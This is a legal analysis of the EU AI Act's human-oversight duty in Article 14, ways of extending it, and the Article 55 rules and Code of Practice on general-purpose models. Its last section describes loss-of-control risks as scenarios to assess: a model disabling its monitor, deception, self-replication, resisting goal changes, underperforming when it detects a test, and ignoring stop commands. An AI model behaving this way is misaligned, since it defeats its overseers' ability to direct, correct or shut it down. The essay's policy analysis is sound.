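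Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a program is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan do repay it. Huq's right is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality. Someone wronged by a flawed program would be entitled to a better program, but not necessarily to human review.

Cary Coglianese, who directs a research programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses the argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He adds that some people prefer to deal with machines. eBay offers buyers and sellers an automated tool for settling disputes, and those who use it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. He thinks people may one day demand a right to a machine decision. The eBay example has limited force,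 though, because a customer who dislikes the tool can shop elsewhere, while a welfare claimant has no alternative to the state.

Huq's argument barely weakens Article 14, which gives nobody a right to a human decision. Even a well-calibrated program needs people to test it, monitor it and correct it when it drifts. Coglianese wants governments to test their tools thoroughly and audit them repeatedly, which is compatible with much of what the Act requires. Huq's argument does weaken the primacy reading. If even a person who stands to lose her benefits has no general right to a human decision, an abstract principle that humans should make the final decision needs some other basis.

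However, Huq would not use machines where a decision involves ethical or morally charged judgements, or where no measurable quantity captures what the decision is about. A program can be well calibrated about who will repay a loan, but not about how much hardship a bank should tolerate before it evicts a family, because no later event will show whether the answer was right. Even on Huq's account, human authority over such questions may therefore remain justified even if machines become more accurate.

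### Dignity, legitimacy and accountability

Defenders of human decisions can reply that accuracy is the wrong test. They can argue that having a machine judge people fails to respect their dignity. Recital 27 mentions dignity. The philosopher and lawyer Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Koulu discusses, wants the law to protect what nobody can count or compute about a person. Being able to contest an automated decision is central to that protection.

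Huq reverses this argument. A claimant who appears before a busy official must let a powerful stranger, who may dislike her, assess her failings. A machine is impersonal and does not look down on anyone, so a machine's assessment may sometimes be better for her dignity. He also suspects that what seems dehumanising to adults today will seem ordinary to their children.

Both sides may be right about different people. Some applicants would rather explain an unpaid bill to a person, and others would rather tell nobody. If so, dignity supports letting applicants choose, roughly as a right to opt out of automated decisions does. It gives less support to Article 14, which doesn't require the overseer to meet the applicant. Koulu's second article describes meeting the judge as part of what makes a trial fair, because it lets people feel heard. An overseer who only watches a dashboard cannot give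 applicants that experience.

The argument from legitimacy rests on whether humans can take part in a procedure and understand it, not on how they feel. The philosopher John Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must allow both. By this standard, a program that distributed benefits perfectly could still lack legitimacy if nobody took part in its decisions or could understand them. Koulu adds that legal systems rely on the discretion of judges and officials to make strict rules reasonable. She cites Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that even delays in court proceedings may be useful, since they give a judge time to think.

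This reply is better than the one from dignity because it holds even if the system's predictions improve. But it applies mainly to public power, since a court or a benefits office needs legitimacy in a way that a chain of shops choosing its suppliers does not. And if citizens must be able to understand and influence how the state decides, an overseer with a stop button provides only a small part of what is needed.

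The argument from accountability is more practical. Corrêa and colleagues point out that liability serves to compensate victims and deter people from breaking the rules, and that so far only humans can pay compensation or be deterred. If a doctor reviews and confirms an AI diagnosis, the patient can hold a person accountable for a mistake.

Accountability requires someone to answer for the system, but it does not require a human to have the final say. A patient can sue a hospital, and an authority can fine a provider, even if no individual approved the output. Companies can pay damages and respond to fines, and the law has long treated them as persons for this purpose. A named overseer may help investigators find out what happened, but she may also take blame that belongs to her employer.

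### A program more accurate than its overseer

The two readings differ most clearly when a system outperforms every available overseer. Suppose a hospital uses a program to rank emergency patients by urgency, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. To use invented figures, the program misjudges 200 of 10,000 patients a year, while the best nurse the hospital can find would misjudge 600 working alone.

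The hospital lets the nurse override the program. She notices and corrects 60 of its 200 errors (30%), but she also wrongly changes 98 of its 9,800 correct results (1%). Her overrides raise the total number of errors from 200 to 238.

More generally, overrides reduce the number of errors only if

*c × e > w × (1 − e)*

where *e* is the program's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *w* the share of its correct results that she spoils. With these figures, she would have to spoil fewer than about 6 in 1,000 correct results to be of use. If the provider halved the program's error rate and she still corrected 30% of the errors, the limit would fall to about 3 in 1,000. The better the program becomes, the more restraint she needs.

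She could still be useful on the instrumental reading, because the Act defines risk by the severity of harm as well as its probability. The 60 errors she corrects may include five heart attacks that the program classified as indigestion, while most of the 98 she introduces may only make someone wait half an hour longer. In that case she would save lives despite increasing the total number of errors.

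A program's usual accuracy also does not protect patients from a sudden fault. If a software update made it read Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius, a nurse who is normally less accurate than the program at judging urgency could still see that something was wrong and stop the program.

The hospital could also let her raise a patient's urgency but never lower it, or use a second AI system that detects more faults than she does. These options separate the readings:

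| Question | Instrumental reading | Primacy reading | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person be able to stop the program? | Yes, if this prevents harm | Yes | Yes, as appropriate and proportionate |
| May the provider block overrides that lower a patient's urgency? | Yes, if this prevents harm | No | Unclear |
| May a second AI system replace the nurse entirely? | Yes, if it prevents more harm | No | No |
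| May the provider leave out human oversight if it can prove that oversight increases harm? | Yes | No | No express exception |

It is unclear whether a provider may block overrides, because paragraph 4(d) includes the power to override or reverse an output, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that the power is not appropriate where it would mainly delay urgent treatment. A regulator could answer that the phrase allows the provider to adapt the power but not to remove half of it.

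The best textual evidence for primacy is Article 14(1), which requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system, however good the alternatives are. Corrêa and colleagues note that other technologies can also carry out oversight, and are preferable where there is far more information than people can process, as in monitoring an electricity grid. The Act lets an overseer use such tools. According to Wojdyło's In Principle article, machines may inform the overseer, but a person must still understand what the system is doing.

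The instrumental reading can explain this requirement too. Speed limits are safety rules, yet they also bind skilled drivers who would be safe at a higher speed, because a uniform limit is easier to enforce than one that depends on each driver's skill. The legislators may likewise have judged that human oversight reduces risk in most high-risk systems, and decided against an exception for providers who claim that theirs is different because those providers would be assessing their own products.

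The rest of the article fits the instrumental reading better. The measures vary with the risk, and police and border authorities may be exempt from the two-person check. If the legislators had insisted on a human's final say as a matter of principle, they probably would not have given it up where the state's power over individuals is greatest. On balance, Article 14 is a safety rule that the legislators relied on humans to carry out. Their belief in human primacy may help explain that choice, but they did not make human primacy a legal condition.

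The hospital therefore needs a nurse who can intervene, but it need not encourage her to trust her own judgement over the program's. It could tell her to override a result only if she knows something the program does not, for instance that a patient has just fainted in the waiting room. This would probably reduce the number of bad overrides. It would also satisfy a moderate version of primacy, since people wrote the instruction and can withdraw it. Final authority would rest with the hospital's management more than with the nurse.

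### Whose authority primacy protects

The principle that humans should have the last word does not specify which humans. In the hospital, it could be the patient, the nurse or the public, and their interests may conflict. A patient who knows the figures might want the program's ranking without interference from the nurse. Respect for that patient's autonomy would then count against the nurse's authority. This possibility is mostly missing from the sources that ground oversight in autonomy, because they refer to "humans" as if all humans had the same interests.

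The primacy reading is closer to control over the system than to the other wider kinds of control. In Recital 27, the legislators want AI to function in a way that humans can control, and want the principles applied to AI models as well as systems. This wording is too general for an engineer to know what to build, but it concerns the AI itself and not only its use.

The guidelines and the Declaration offer much less support for collective human control. They mostly give authority to people who use an AI system, supervise it or live with its results. The guidelines do cover the long-term effects of AI on society and democracy, but under societal and environmental well-being, a requirement separate from human oversight. Recital 27 also separates the two, and it provides for monitoring and assessing these effects but gives no one the power to limit them.

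A lawyer could also argue that Article 14 requires oversight to guard against risks to democracy. The article aims to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and recital 1 includes democracy and the rule of law in the protection of those rights. However, Article 14 gives this task to someone who watches one system. A nurse overseeing a program can see that it has misread a temperature, but not whether her country is handing too many of its decisions to machines.

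Karen Yeung, whose work Koulu discusses, addresses that question more directly. She argues that the effects of algorithmic decisions accumulate and that lawyers should assess them for society as a whole, as well as for individuals and groups. She also thinks that present generations have a duty to preserve legal protection for future ones, a duty that debates about individual rights tend to neglect. Danaher's demand for participation also extends beyond individuals, at least for public decisions.

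Both arguments could support a law that reserves certain decisions for humans even where machines are more accurate. But lawmakers would have to make that case themselves, because it is not in Article 14 or the texts behind it.

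## How a rule for some systems could become a rule for all

Inside the EU, anyone who wants Article 14 to cover all AI has to persuade the Commission, the legislature or the courts to extend it. Outside the EU, governments can agree on a new human right, and other parliaments can pass their own oversight laws.

### Adding uses to Annex III

The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses without a new statute by adopting a delegated act, which can amend non-essential parts of an EU law. The human oversight duty in Article 14 then applies to the new use automatically.

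*Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets two conditions for adding a use to the list in Annex III. The use must fall within an area the annex already covers, such as education, employment or law enforcement, and it must pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. A program that predicts which pupils will drop out of school could therefore be added if it were risky enough, but an agent that writes code for a software company could not, however dangerous it was, because ordinary software development is not one of the areas.

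To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria. One is how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override a harmful decision. Others include whether the people affected can avoid the system and how easily someone can reverse the result. Human control is thus one factor in measuring risk, which fits the reading of Article 14 as a safety rule. Oddly, this means the Commission may decide not to list a new use partly because people can override the system, even though the provider of a CV-sorting program cannot escape the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a recruiter.

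Parliament and the Council can each block an addition. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, either has three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The same power lets the Commission remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, if overall protection does not fall.

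Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess each year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changes. The Commission produced the first assessment in May 2026. It must also complete two wider reviews, reporting by 2 August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas and by 2 August 2029 on the Act as a whole, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can recommend a new area in these reports, but only the legislature can add one.

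Even if the Commission used its power to add uses to the list every year, the Act would require human oversight only for the listed uses, and only while the systems are in use.

### What the EU legislature has extended so far

The legislature could delete the words "high-risk" from Article 14. The Commission would have to propose the change, and Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council would have to agree. They could do this without showing that a principle of human control already exists.

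The Omnibus contains a small example of a rule for some systems becoming a rule for all. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data about ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In 2026 the legislators extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, reasoning that bias can arise there too, for instance in tools that assess applications for public permits. Similar reasoning could also apply to oversight, since people can misuse or misread systems that are not high-risk. However, oversight is a duty, while the legislators extended only a permission and specified that nobody outside the high-risk category has to look for bias.

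The legislators were less willing to keep a duty that applied to everyone. Article 4 had required all providers and deployers of AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy (the knowledge to use AI competently). Since the Omnibus, providers and deployers only have to take measures to support AI literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level. The legislators explained that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones. Designing every AI system so that people can oversee it would cost far more than training staff, so the same objection to a general duty would be stronger.

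The new ban on sexual images of real people without their consent, by contrast, applies to any AI system, whatever its risk category. A provider breaches it by selling a system without reasonable safeguards to prevent such images and correct misuse, if the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system. The legislators mention training the system to refuse requests as one possible safeguard. This rule comes closer to control over the system than Article 14 does, because the provider has to shape what the AI will do and not just give someone a stop button. It covers only one narrow kind of output, but it shows that the legislature will regulate all AI when it considers a harm urgent.

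A general oversight law is therefore legally possible but, based on the evidence from 2026, politically unlikely for now. Its supporters would probably do better to start with a specific harm than with the idea of human control.

### The clause that Parliament lost

Judges could try to reach the same result without new legislation. They might reason by analogy, extending a rule to a case that lawmakers overlooked but that resembles the ones they covered. They might also reason from Article 14's purpose, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, because a system outside the high-risk list can create the same risks.

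The duty can be extended to other systems by analogy only if legislators left those systems out unintentionally. The main counterargument is that the omission was deliberate, and the history of the Act supports it.

In June 2023, Parliament adopted its amendments to the Commission's proposal by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Union's summary. One amendment, published on EUR-Lex, would have added an Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems". It would have required everyone covered by the law to make their "best efforts" to develop and use AI in line with six principles. The first was human agency and oversight, which Parliament defined in almost the same words that now appear in Recital 27. The article would also have covered foundation models, Parliament's term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

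The final Act has no such article. The definition remains in the recital, where the legislators describe the principles as non-binding. The Omnibus later added a different Article 4a, which permits the processing of sensitive data.

The legislators had a text covering all AI in front of them, so a judge can hardly treat the absence of a general oversight duty as a mistake. The Act's separate rules for the most capable models strengthen this argument, because they show that the legislators considered dangers beyond the high-risk list and chose other duties to address those dangers.

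Dropping Parliament's clause does not prove that the legislators rejected a general duty to provide human oversight. Negotiators drop clauses for many reasons, and some may have thought this one unnecessary because the recital contained the same ideas. The clause also would not have created such a duty. It stated that operators of AI systems could apply the principles through other articles, technical standards and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation".

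That reply does not help the argument for analogy much. Parliament proposed only a best-efforts promise for all AI, and even that did not become a binding article. It would be strange for a court to find a stricter duty in the adopted text.

Companies also need to know their duties in advance. *The Court of Justice in 2009*, by Skouris, describes the *Heinrich* case, in which staff at Vienna airport refused to let a traveller board because of items in his hand luggage. The EU had never published the annex meant to list the prohibited items, and the Court held that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. Article 14 is public, but it raises a similar concern about legal certainty. A firm that reads "high-risk AI systems" should not learn from a judgment, after selling its product, that the phrase meant all AI systems and that it faces a fine of up to €15 million.

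Interpretation is more promising where another law already imposes a broad duty. In a recital to its original proposal, the Commission said that AI in products outside the high-risk category must still be safe, and that general product safety law would serve as a "safety net". Suppose a heating controller learns a household's habits and turns the radiators off during a cold spell. A court deciding whether the product was safe could ask whether the owner could override it. The court could use Article 14 as evidence of what careful manufacturers do, although the article would impose no duty on this one.

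A series of such judgments could make human oversight during use a normal expectation for many consumer products. This would happen slowly, and only where somebody had suffered harm or an authority had brought a case.

### How the Court of Justice finds a general principle

General principles of EU law are unwritten but have constitutional rank. National courts must set aside national legislation that conflicts with them, so recognizing human control as a general principle would have consequences far beyond the AI Act.

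*Mangold*, from 2005, is the best-known example of the Court finding such a principle behind a piece of legislation. In 2003, a lawyer hired Werner Mangold, then 56, on an eight-month contract. German law let employers give workers aged 52 or over a fixed-term contract without any particular reason. Mangold argued that the law discriminated against him because of his age.

An EU directive prohibited age discrimination at work, but Germany's deadline for implementing it had not yet passed. The Court of Justice of the European Union first examined the German rule and accepted its purpose of helping unemployed older people find work. However, the rule applied to everyone over the age threshold, including people who already had a job, and could keep them out of stable employment until they retired. The Court considered this more than the aim required.

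The Court overcame the problem of the deadline by separating the principle from the directive. It reasoned that the directive only set up a framework for combating discrimination, and that the principle itself came from "various international instruments" and the member states' shared constitutional traditions. The principle therefore applied before the deadline, and the German court had to disregard the rule.

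The Court confirmed this approach in *Kücükdeveci* (2010). German law excluded an employee's years of work before the age of 25 from the calculation of the notice period for dismissal. *CJEU*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), records that the Court found this incompatible with the principle of non-discrimination on grounds of age "as given expression by" the directive. The Court also cited the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which had by then become binding and expressly prohibits age discrimination. The national court had to apply the principle even though both parties were private.

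The directive gave expression to the principle of equal treatment, but as Schiek (2010) explains, the Court again held that the prohibition did not derive from the directive. Supporters of a general principle of human control could likewise describe Article 14 as one expression of that principle, but they would need to find the principle's source outside the AI Act.

The Court has reason to be careful. De Mol (2010), in *Kücükdeveci*, recounts that *Mangold* drew criticism from scholars, member states and several of the Court's own advocates general. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, had to decide whether the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. In 2010 it found no sufficiently serious breach, but it did not endorse the Court's reasoning. It said its finding did not depend on whether the principle could really be derived from shared constitutional traditions.

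### Why *Audiolux* is the closer case

In *Audiolux* (C-101/08), decided between those two judgments, minority shareholders argued that several EU company laws rested on a principle that anyone who takes control of a company must offer to buy the remaining shares on the same terms. The Court refused to recognise that principle. Skouris, then its president, summarised the reasoning, and each step makes it harder to derive a general rule from Article 14.

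**Provisions in ordinary legislation are not enough to establish a general principle.** The Court held that some EU rules protecting minority shareholders did not establish one, particularly where those rules granted only well-defined rights. EU rules on human involvement are similarly scattered. Schwemer and Koivisto list several examples on Verfassungsblog besides Article 14. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to involve qualified staff when handling complaints about their decisions to remove content. The copyright directive provides for human review after a platform blocks an upload, and the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions.

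These rules show that EU lawmakers often use humans as a safeguard, but they give the human different tasks. Platform staff reconsider a decision after somebody complains, whereas an overseer under Article 14 watches a system whether or not anybody complains. Each rule has its own limits, so together they resemble the company laws in *Audiolux*.

The shareholders also relied on the general principle of equal treatment. The Court replied that this principle could not by itself create a specific obligation for the dominant shareholder or determine which of several possible protections to choose.

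A supporter of human control would probably rely on dignity or on fundamental rights in general. The best authority for that argument is a line of judgments, quoted on Verfassungsblog, in which the Court held that the need for safeguards is "all the greater" when an automated process interferes with fundamental rights. These judgments apply to more than high-risk AI. But an independent audit, a right of appeal or a better program can also be a safeguard. The Court would still have to explain why the Charter requires human oversight in particular, especially if a human reviewer would make more mistakes than the program.

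**The oversight duty depends on legislative choices.** An obligation to buy shares requires someone to weigh the interests of large and small investors and write precise rules in advance. Article 14 required many similar choices. Legislators decided which systems to cover, which measures a provider could leave to the deployer, and when the police did not need a second person to confirm a match. A court that extended the duty to all AI would have to make these choices again for translation programs, video games and spam filters.

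A constitutional principle has to be general. The Court contrasted the constitutional status of general principles with the detail of the rule the shareholders wanted. A duty to keep an overseer aware of automation bias is clearly too detailed to be such a principle.

Supporters could meet this last point by reducing the principle to a single sentence, such as "humans must be able to control AI", which is abstract enough. They would then need a source like those in *Mangold*, and the available sources are weak. The Charter does not mention AI or human oversight, the Declaration on Digital Rights is only declaratory, and most national constitutions in the EU are older than the technology. Such a short principle would also settle few cases. The Sofia court in the *DZI* case, for example, could not use it to decide whether an expert has to check a program's calculations by hand.

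A principle of human control would also face a practical obstacle, because setting aside a national law does not put a stop button into a product. When the German court set aside the special rule for older workers in *Mangold*, the ordinary rule that a fixed-term contract needs a reason could apply in its place. A principle of human control could at most remove a conflicting national law, such as one that let a tax office use software to reject objections with no human available, and only if that law fell within the scope of EU law.

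Even there, the Court might not need a new principle. The Charter already guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing, and a taxpayer could argue that an objection nobody reads is not an effective remedy. The same right could settle the question in *DZI*. If the Court relies on that right, it will protect people in individual cases without deciding whether a general principle of human control exists.

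On present evidence, an attempt to derive such a principle from Article 14 would very likely fail. That could change if many member states wrote human control of AI into their constitutions, because the Court would then have the kind of source it relied on in *Mangold*.

### A human right to a human decision

International human rights law does not depend on the EU legislature's choices. Governments can create a new right by treaty, or gradually come to accept one through declarations, national laws and court decisions.

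Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, examines how supporters of new human rights have justified them. He identifies three elements: moral claims, an analysis of the problem the right would address, and broad political support. He then considers whether a right to a human decision, also described as a right not to be subject to automated decision-making, fits this pattern. His criteria are mostly descriptive. They can help predict whether a proposed right will gain recognition, but a right that meets them could still be a bad idea.

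People disagree about the moral claims for a general rule. Supporters appeal to dignity and the value of being heard, while Huq doubts that these justify a right to a human decision rather than to a well-calibrated machine. The analysis of the problem is weaker, because although automated decisions have clearly harmed people, experiments on overseers give little reason to assume that a human reviewer will correct bad decisions.

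Political support is broad. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed such a right. Together, the endorsers govern most of the world's population. However, many governments expressed their support in AI ethics guidelines, which are much easier to adopt than a treaty because nobody can enforce them in court.

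The paper distinguishes three versions of the right. People could contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, they could opt out and have a human decide from the start, or the law could exclude machines from certain decisions. According to the paper, it is not always clear whether a human or an AI made a decision. If a judge uses an AI assistant to draft a sentence and changes two words, a defendant who had opted out of machine decisions might feel cheated.

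The choice between these versions matters for collective human control. A right to contest or opt out depends on individuals using it. If 95 in 100 applicants never ask for a human, machines will still make nearly all the decisions, without the country having decided that they should. Excluding machines from a type of decision keeps that role human for everyone. Italy has done this for its courts. Under Law 132 of 2025, only judges may decide how to interpret the law, assess the evidence and rule on a case, even when they use AI in their work.

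All three versions of the human right to a human decision concern decisions about people, so the right would not cover an agent that damages a company's servers without deciding anyone's case. The objection that Article 14 covers only individual decisions, though mistaken about the article, would be largely correct about this right.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 8 obliges the states that join to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements, suited to the context and risks, for activities throughout an AI system's life. This is wider than Article 14 because it is not limited to a list of high-risk uses and covers more than the period in which a system is in use.

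The convention is also much less specific. Article 8 refers to oversight without stating that a human must supervise each system, so a state could argue that it complies by giving a regulator the power to inspect AI companies. The duty binds states, not providers, and each state has some freedom in how it deals with private companies. The convention does not cover national defence or activities that protect national security. It is useful evidence that governments outside the EU accept oversight as a general aim, but a company could not work out from it what to build.

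### Copying by other parliaments

A foreign parliament can adopt a human oversight rule without a legal theory, and South Korea is the best example so far. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a decree that adds detail, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as part of an international move towards regulating AI by risk, after the EU's Act and one in Colorado. The Korean Act has separate rules for generative AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, and the most advanced models.

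The oversight duty belongs to the rules for high-impact AI. Article 34 lists it among five obligations, which also include a risk management plan, explanations of the AI's decisions and measures to protect users, as AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reports. The Korean and European rules differ in several respects:

| | EU, Article 14 | South Korea, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk | High-impact |
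| Main duty | Providers must make oversight possible | Companies must ensure human oversight |
| Detail | Five abilities for the overseer, and a two-person check for biometric matches | Oversight is one item in a list of five duties |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026, with a grace period before fines |

The second row is the most important. Under the Korean law, companies that deploy high-impact AI must ensure human oversight, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. This requirement is close to the sentence Wojdyło found missing from the EU's Act. Because Korea's rule already applies, Korean regulators may learn before European ones whether companies can meet such a duty in practice.

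But Korea also copied the limit on the duty's scope. Its oversight duty applies only to high-impact systems, just as Article 14 applies only to high-risk ones. If twenty more countries passed similar laws, they would establish an international norm of human oversight for sensitive uses, but they would also strengthen the argument that lawmakers everywhere consider the duty unsuitable for other uses.

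Such laws can still affect products sold in other countries. Korea's Act applies to some companies outside the country, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. A provider that sells recruitment software in Seoul and Madrid may prefer to build one set of controls for all its customers. A customer in a country with no AI law would then get a stop button without having a legal right to it.

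Britain might follow the same pattern. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. It also thinks developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that responsibility should lie with whoever can best prevent harm. The committee's adviser, Karen Yeung, stresses the accumulated effects of algorithmic decisions in her own work, but the committee's summary concentrates on discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI. These are closer to the concerns of Article 14 than to collective human control.

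### Which routes lead to which kind of control

The routes differ more in what they could achieve than in how likely they are to succeed:

| Route | Oversight in use | Control over the system | Collective human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to Annex III | For more uses, but only in existing areas | No | No |
| New EU legislation | For all AI | Yes, with new duties for developers | In part, within the EU's powers |
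| Interpretation | Case by case, mainly through other laws | Very little | No |
| General principle of EU law | At most, a limit on some national laws | No | No |
| Human rights law | Human review of some decisions, and broad duties for states | Very little | In part, if it reserves decisions for humans |
| Laws in other countries | For whatever systems each parliament chooses | Yes, with new duties for developers | Yes, within each country |

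**Oversight in use** is the only kind of oversight for which Article 14 provides most of the text a general rule would need. A legislature could extend the article's five abilities to more systems and adjust them for simple products. Routes that avoid legislation could make minor additions.

To require control over the system, a legislature would have to write duties that Article 14 does not contain, such as a duty to test, before release, whether an AI obeys a command to stop. The article would save little drafting, but it might help politically, because lawmakers could present the new law as the next step after one they had already accepted.

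**Collective human control** depends more on national parliaments than on the EU. Most of the AI Act rests on the EU's power over the internal market, which is a doubtful basis for deciding which judgments a country's courts and welfare offices must leave to people. Italy's rule for judges is not based on the wording of Article 14. A parliament that wanted to go further would have to decide, for each public task, whether to keep a human even if a machine would do the work better.

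## The Act's separate rules on models that humans might lose control of

For a legislature that wants to regulate control over AI itself, and not just oversight of its use, the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models is a closer precedent than Article 14. The chapter places extra duties on the developers of the most capable models regardless of how the models are used, so the duties apply even if customers use a model only to write code or plan holidays.

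### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools.

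The threshold lets this part of the Act expand more easily than the high-risk list. Somebody has to add each new use to Annex III, but the law presumes that a new model poses systemic risk once its training passes the threshold. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the official guidance on safety expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

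### Article 55 and human intent

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four main duties, summarised by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. They must test the model for systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, as worded in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024).

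The four duties don't mention human control, but Recital 110 of the Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. This could happen, for example, if a model acts in ways its developers did not intend and they cannot easily correct it. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

This is weak evidence of a duty to keep control, partly because it is in a recital. The legislators also attribute the concern to "international approaches" and place it in a long list with biological weapons, discrimination and disinformation. Deriving a duty requires treating loss of control as a systemic risk under Article 55, and that term is narrowly defined. Under Article 3(65), quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant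 impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. An engineer who cannot stop one faulty agent has lost control of it, but that alone is hardly a systemic risk.

### How the Code of Practice defines loss of control

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more explicit. The official English text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 1,400 participants.

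This describes control over the system in almost the same words. It is broader than the abilities in Article 14(4), which do not include modifying a model. It also includes the word "reliably", so a stop command that works only most of the time would not give people control in this sense. The drafters list possible causes of losing control, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

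Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, even if their managers consider it remote. The others are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, help with large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

But no company has to sign the Code. The European Commission states that the Code imposes no obligations and only offers providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". As of July 2025, according to CSET, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code, while Meta had announced that it would not sign. Meta would still have to assess systemic risks, but it could propose its own definition of loss of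 control.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

The Code sets out a sequence for managing each risk. Suppose a developer is preparing a model that can work unattended for several days:

1. The developer identifies the risks and writes scenarios for them. In one scenario, the model switches off the program that monitors it because the monitor slows down its work.
2. It analyses each risk. It studies past incidents, tests how able and how inclined the model is to evade monitoring, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
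3. It compares the result with limits that it set beforehand, and leaves a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails.
4. If the risk is acceptable, the developer goes ahead. Otherwise it holds back or restricts the model as necessary, adds safeguards, and starts again from the first step.

Signatories complete the whole sequence at least once before selling the model and run lighter tests throughout its development. They also commit to continue development only if the risks are acceptable, so a bad result can stop training as well as a launch.

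The third step is the hardest to apply to loss of control. For each of the four compulsory risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and they may also take its tendencies into account. Capabilities are a good guide to the danger from biological weapons, because a model that knows nothing about pathogens cannot help anyone make such a weapon. Loss of control depends more on what a model tends to do. If two models can both copy themselves to another server but only one ever tries, they would still fall into the same tier if tiers were based on capabilities alone.

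Tendencies are harder to test, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The Code counts it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. It suggests techniques such as examining the reasoning that the model writes during the test, which works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

CSET also points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must do so in advance, which CSET considers an important safeguard because they then cannot loosen their limits shortly before a launch. However, signatories may update the document that contains the limits, which weakens the safeguard. They must record how and why they changed it and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the responsible Commission department. The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries only where this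 is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A duty to assess the risk of losing control is therefore different from a duty to keep control. Suppose users give a model a million stop commands a day, and tests suggest that it ignores one in 10,000. It would ignore about 100 a day. The developer could still release the model under the Code if it could justify the remaining risk, for instance because a separate mechanism can cut off the model's computing power. Under a law that required the model to obey every stop command, each of those 100 failures would be a breach.

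Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that found this fault and did nothing could break the law. But the article doesn't specify how far the developer must reduce the risk. The Code's examples of safety mitigations include filtering training data, monitoring outputs and limiting access to vetted users, but they don't include an off switch.

### Five differences from Article 14

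| | Article 14 | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of high-risk systems, with related duties for deployers | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| When it applies | While the system is in use, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Throughout the model's life, since August 2025 for new models |
| What people must be able to do | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Nothing specific, though signatories assess the risk that people cannot direct, modify or shut down the model |
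| Whether some risk may remain | Yes, but people must still be able to oversee the system | Yes, if the provider can justify it |
| Who enforces it | Mainly national authorities | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

For a general requirement of human control, the most important gap is that neither Article 14 nor Article 55 requires anyone to be able to control the AI itself. The overseer under Article 14 usually has no power over the underlying model. Article 55 applies to the companies that do have this power, but it does not specify what they must be able to do with it.

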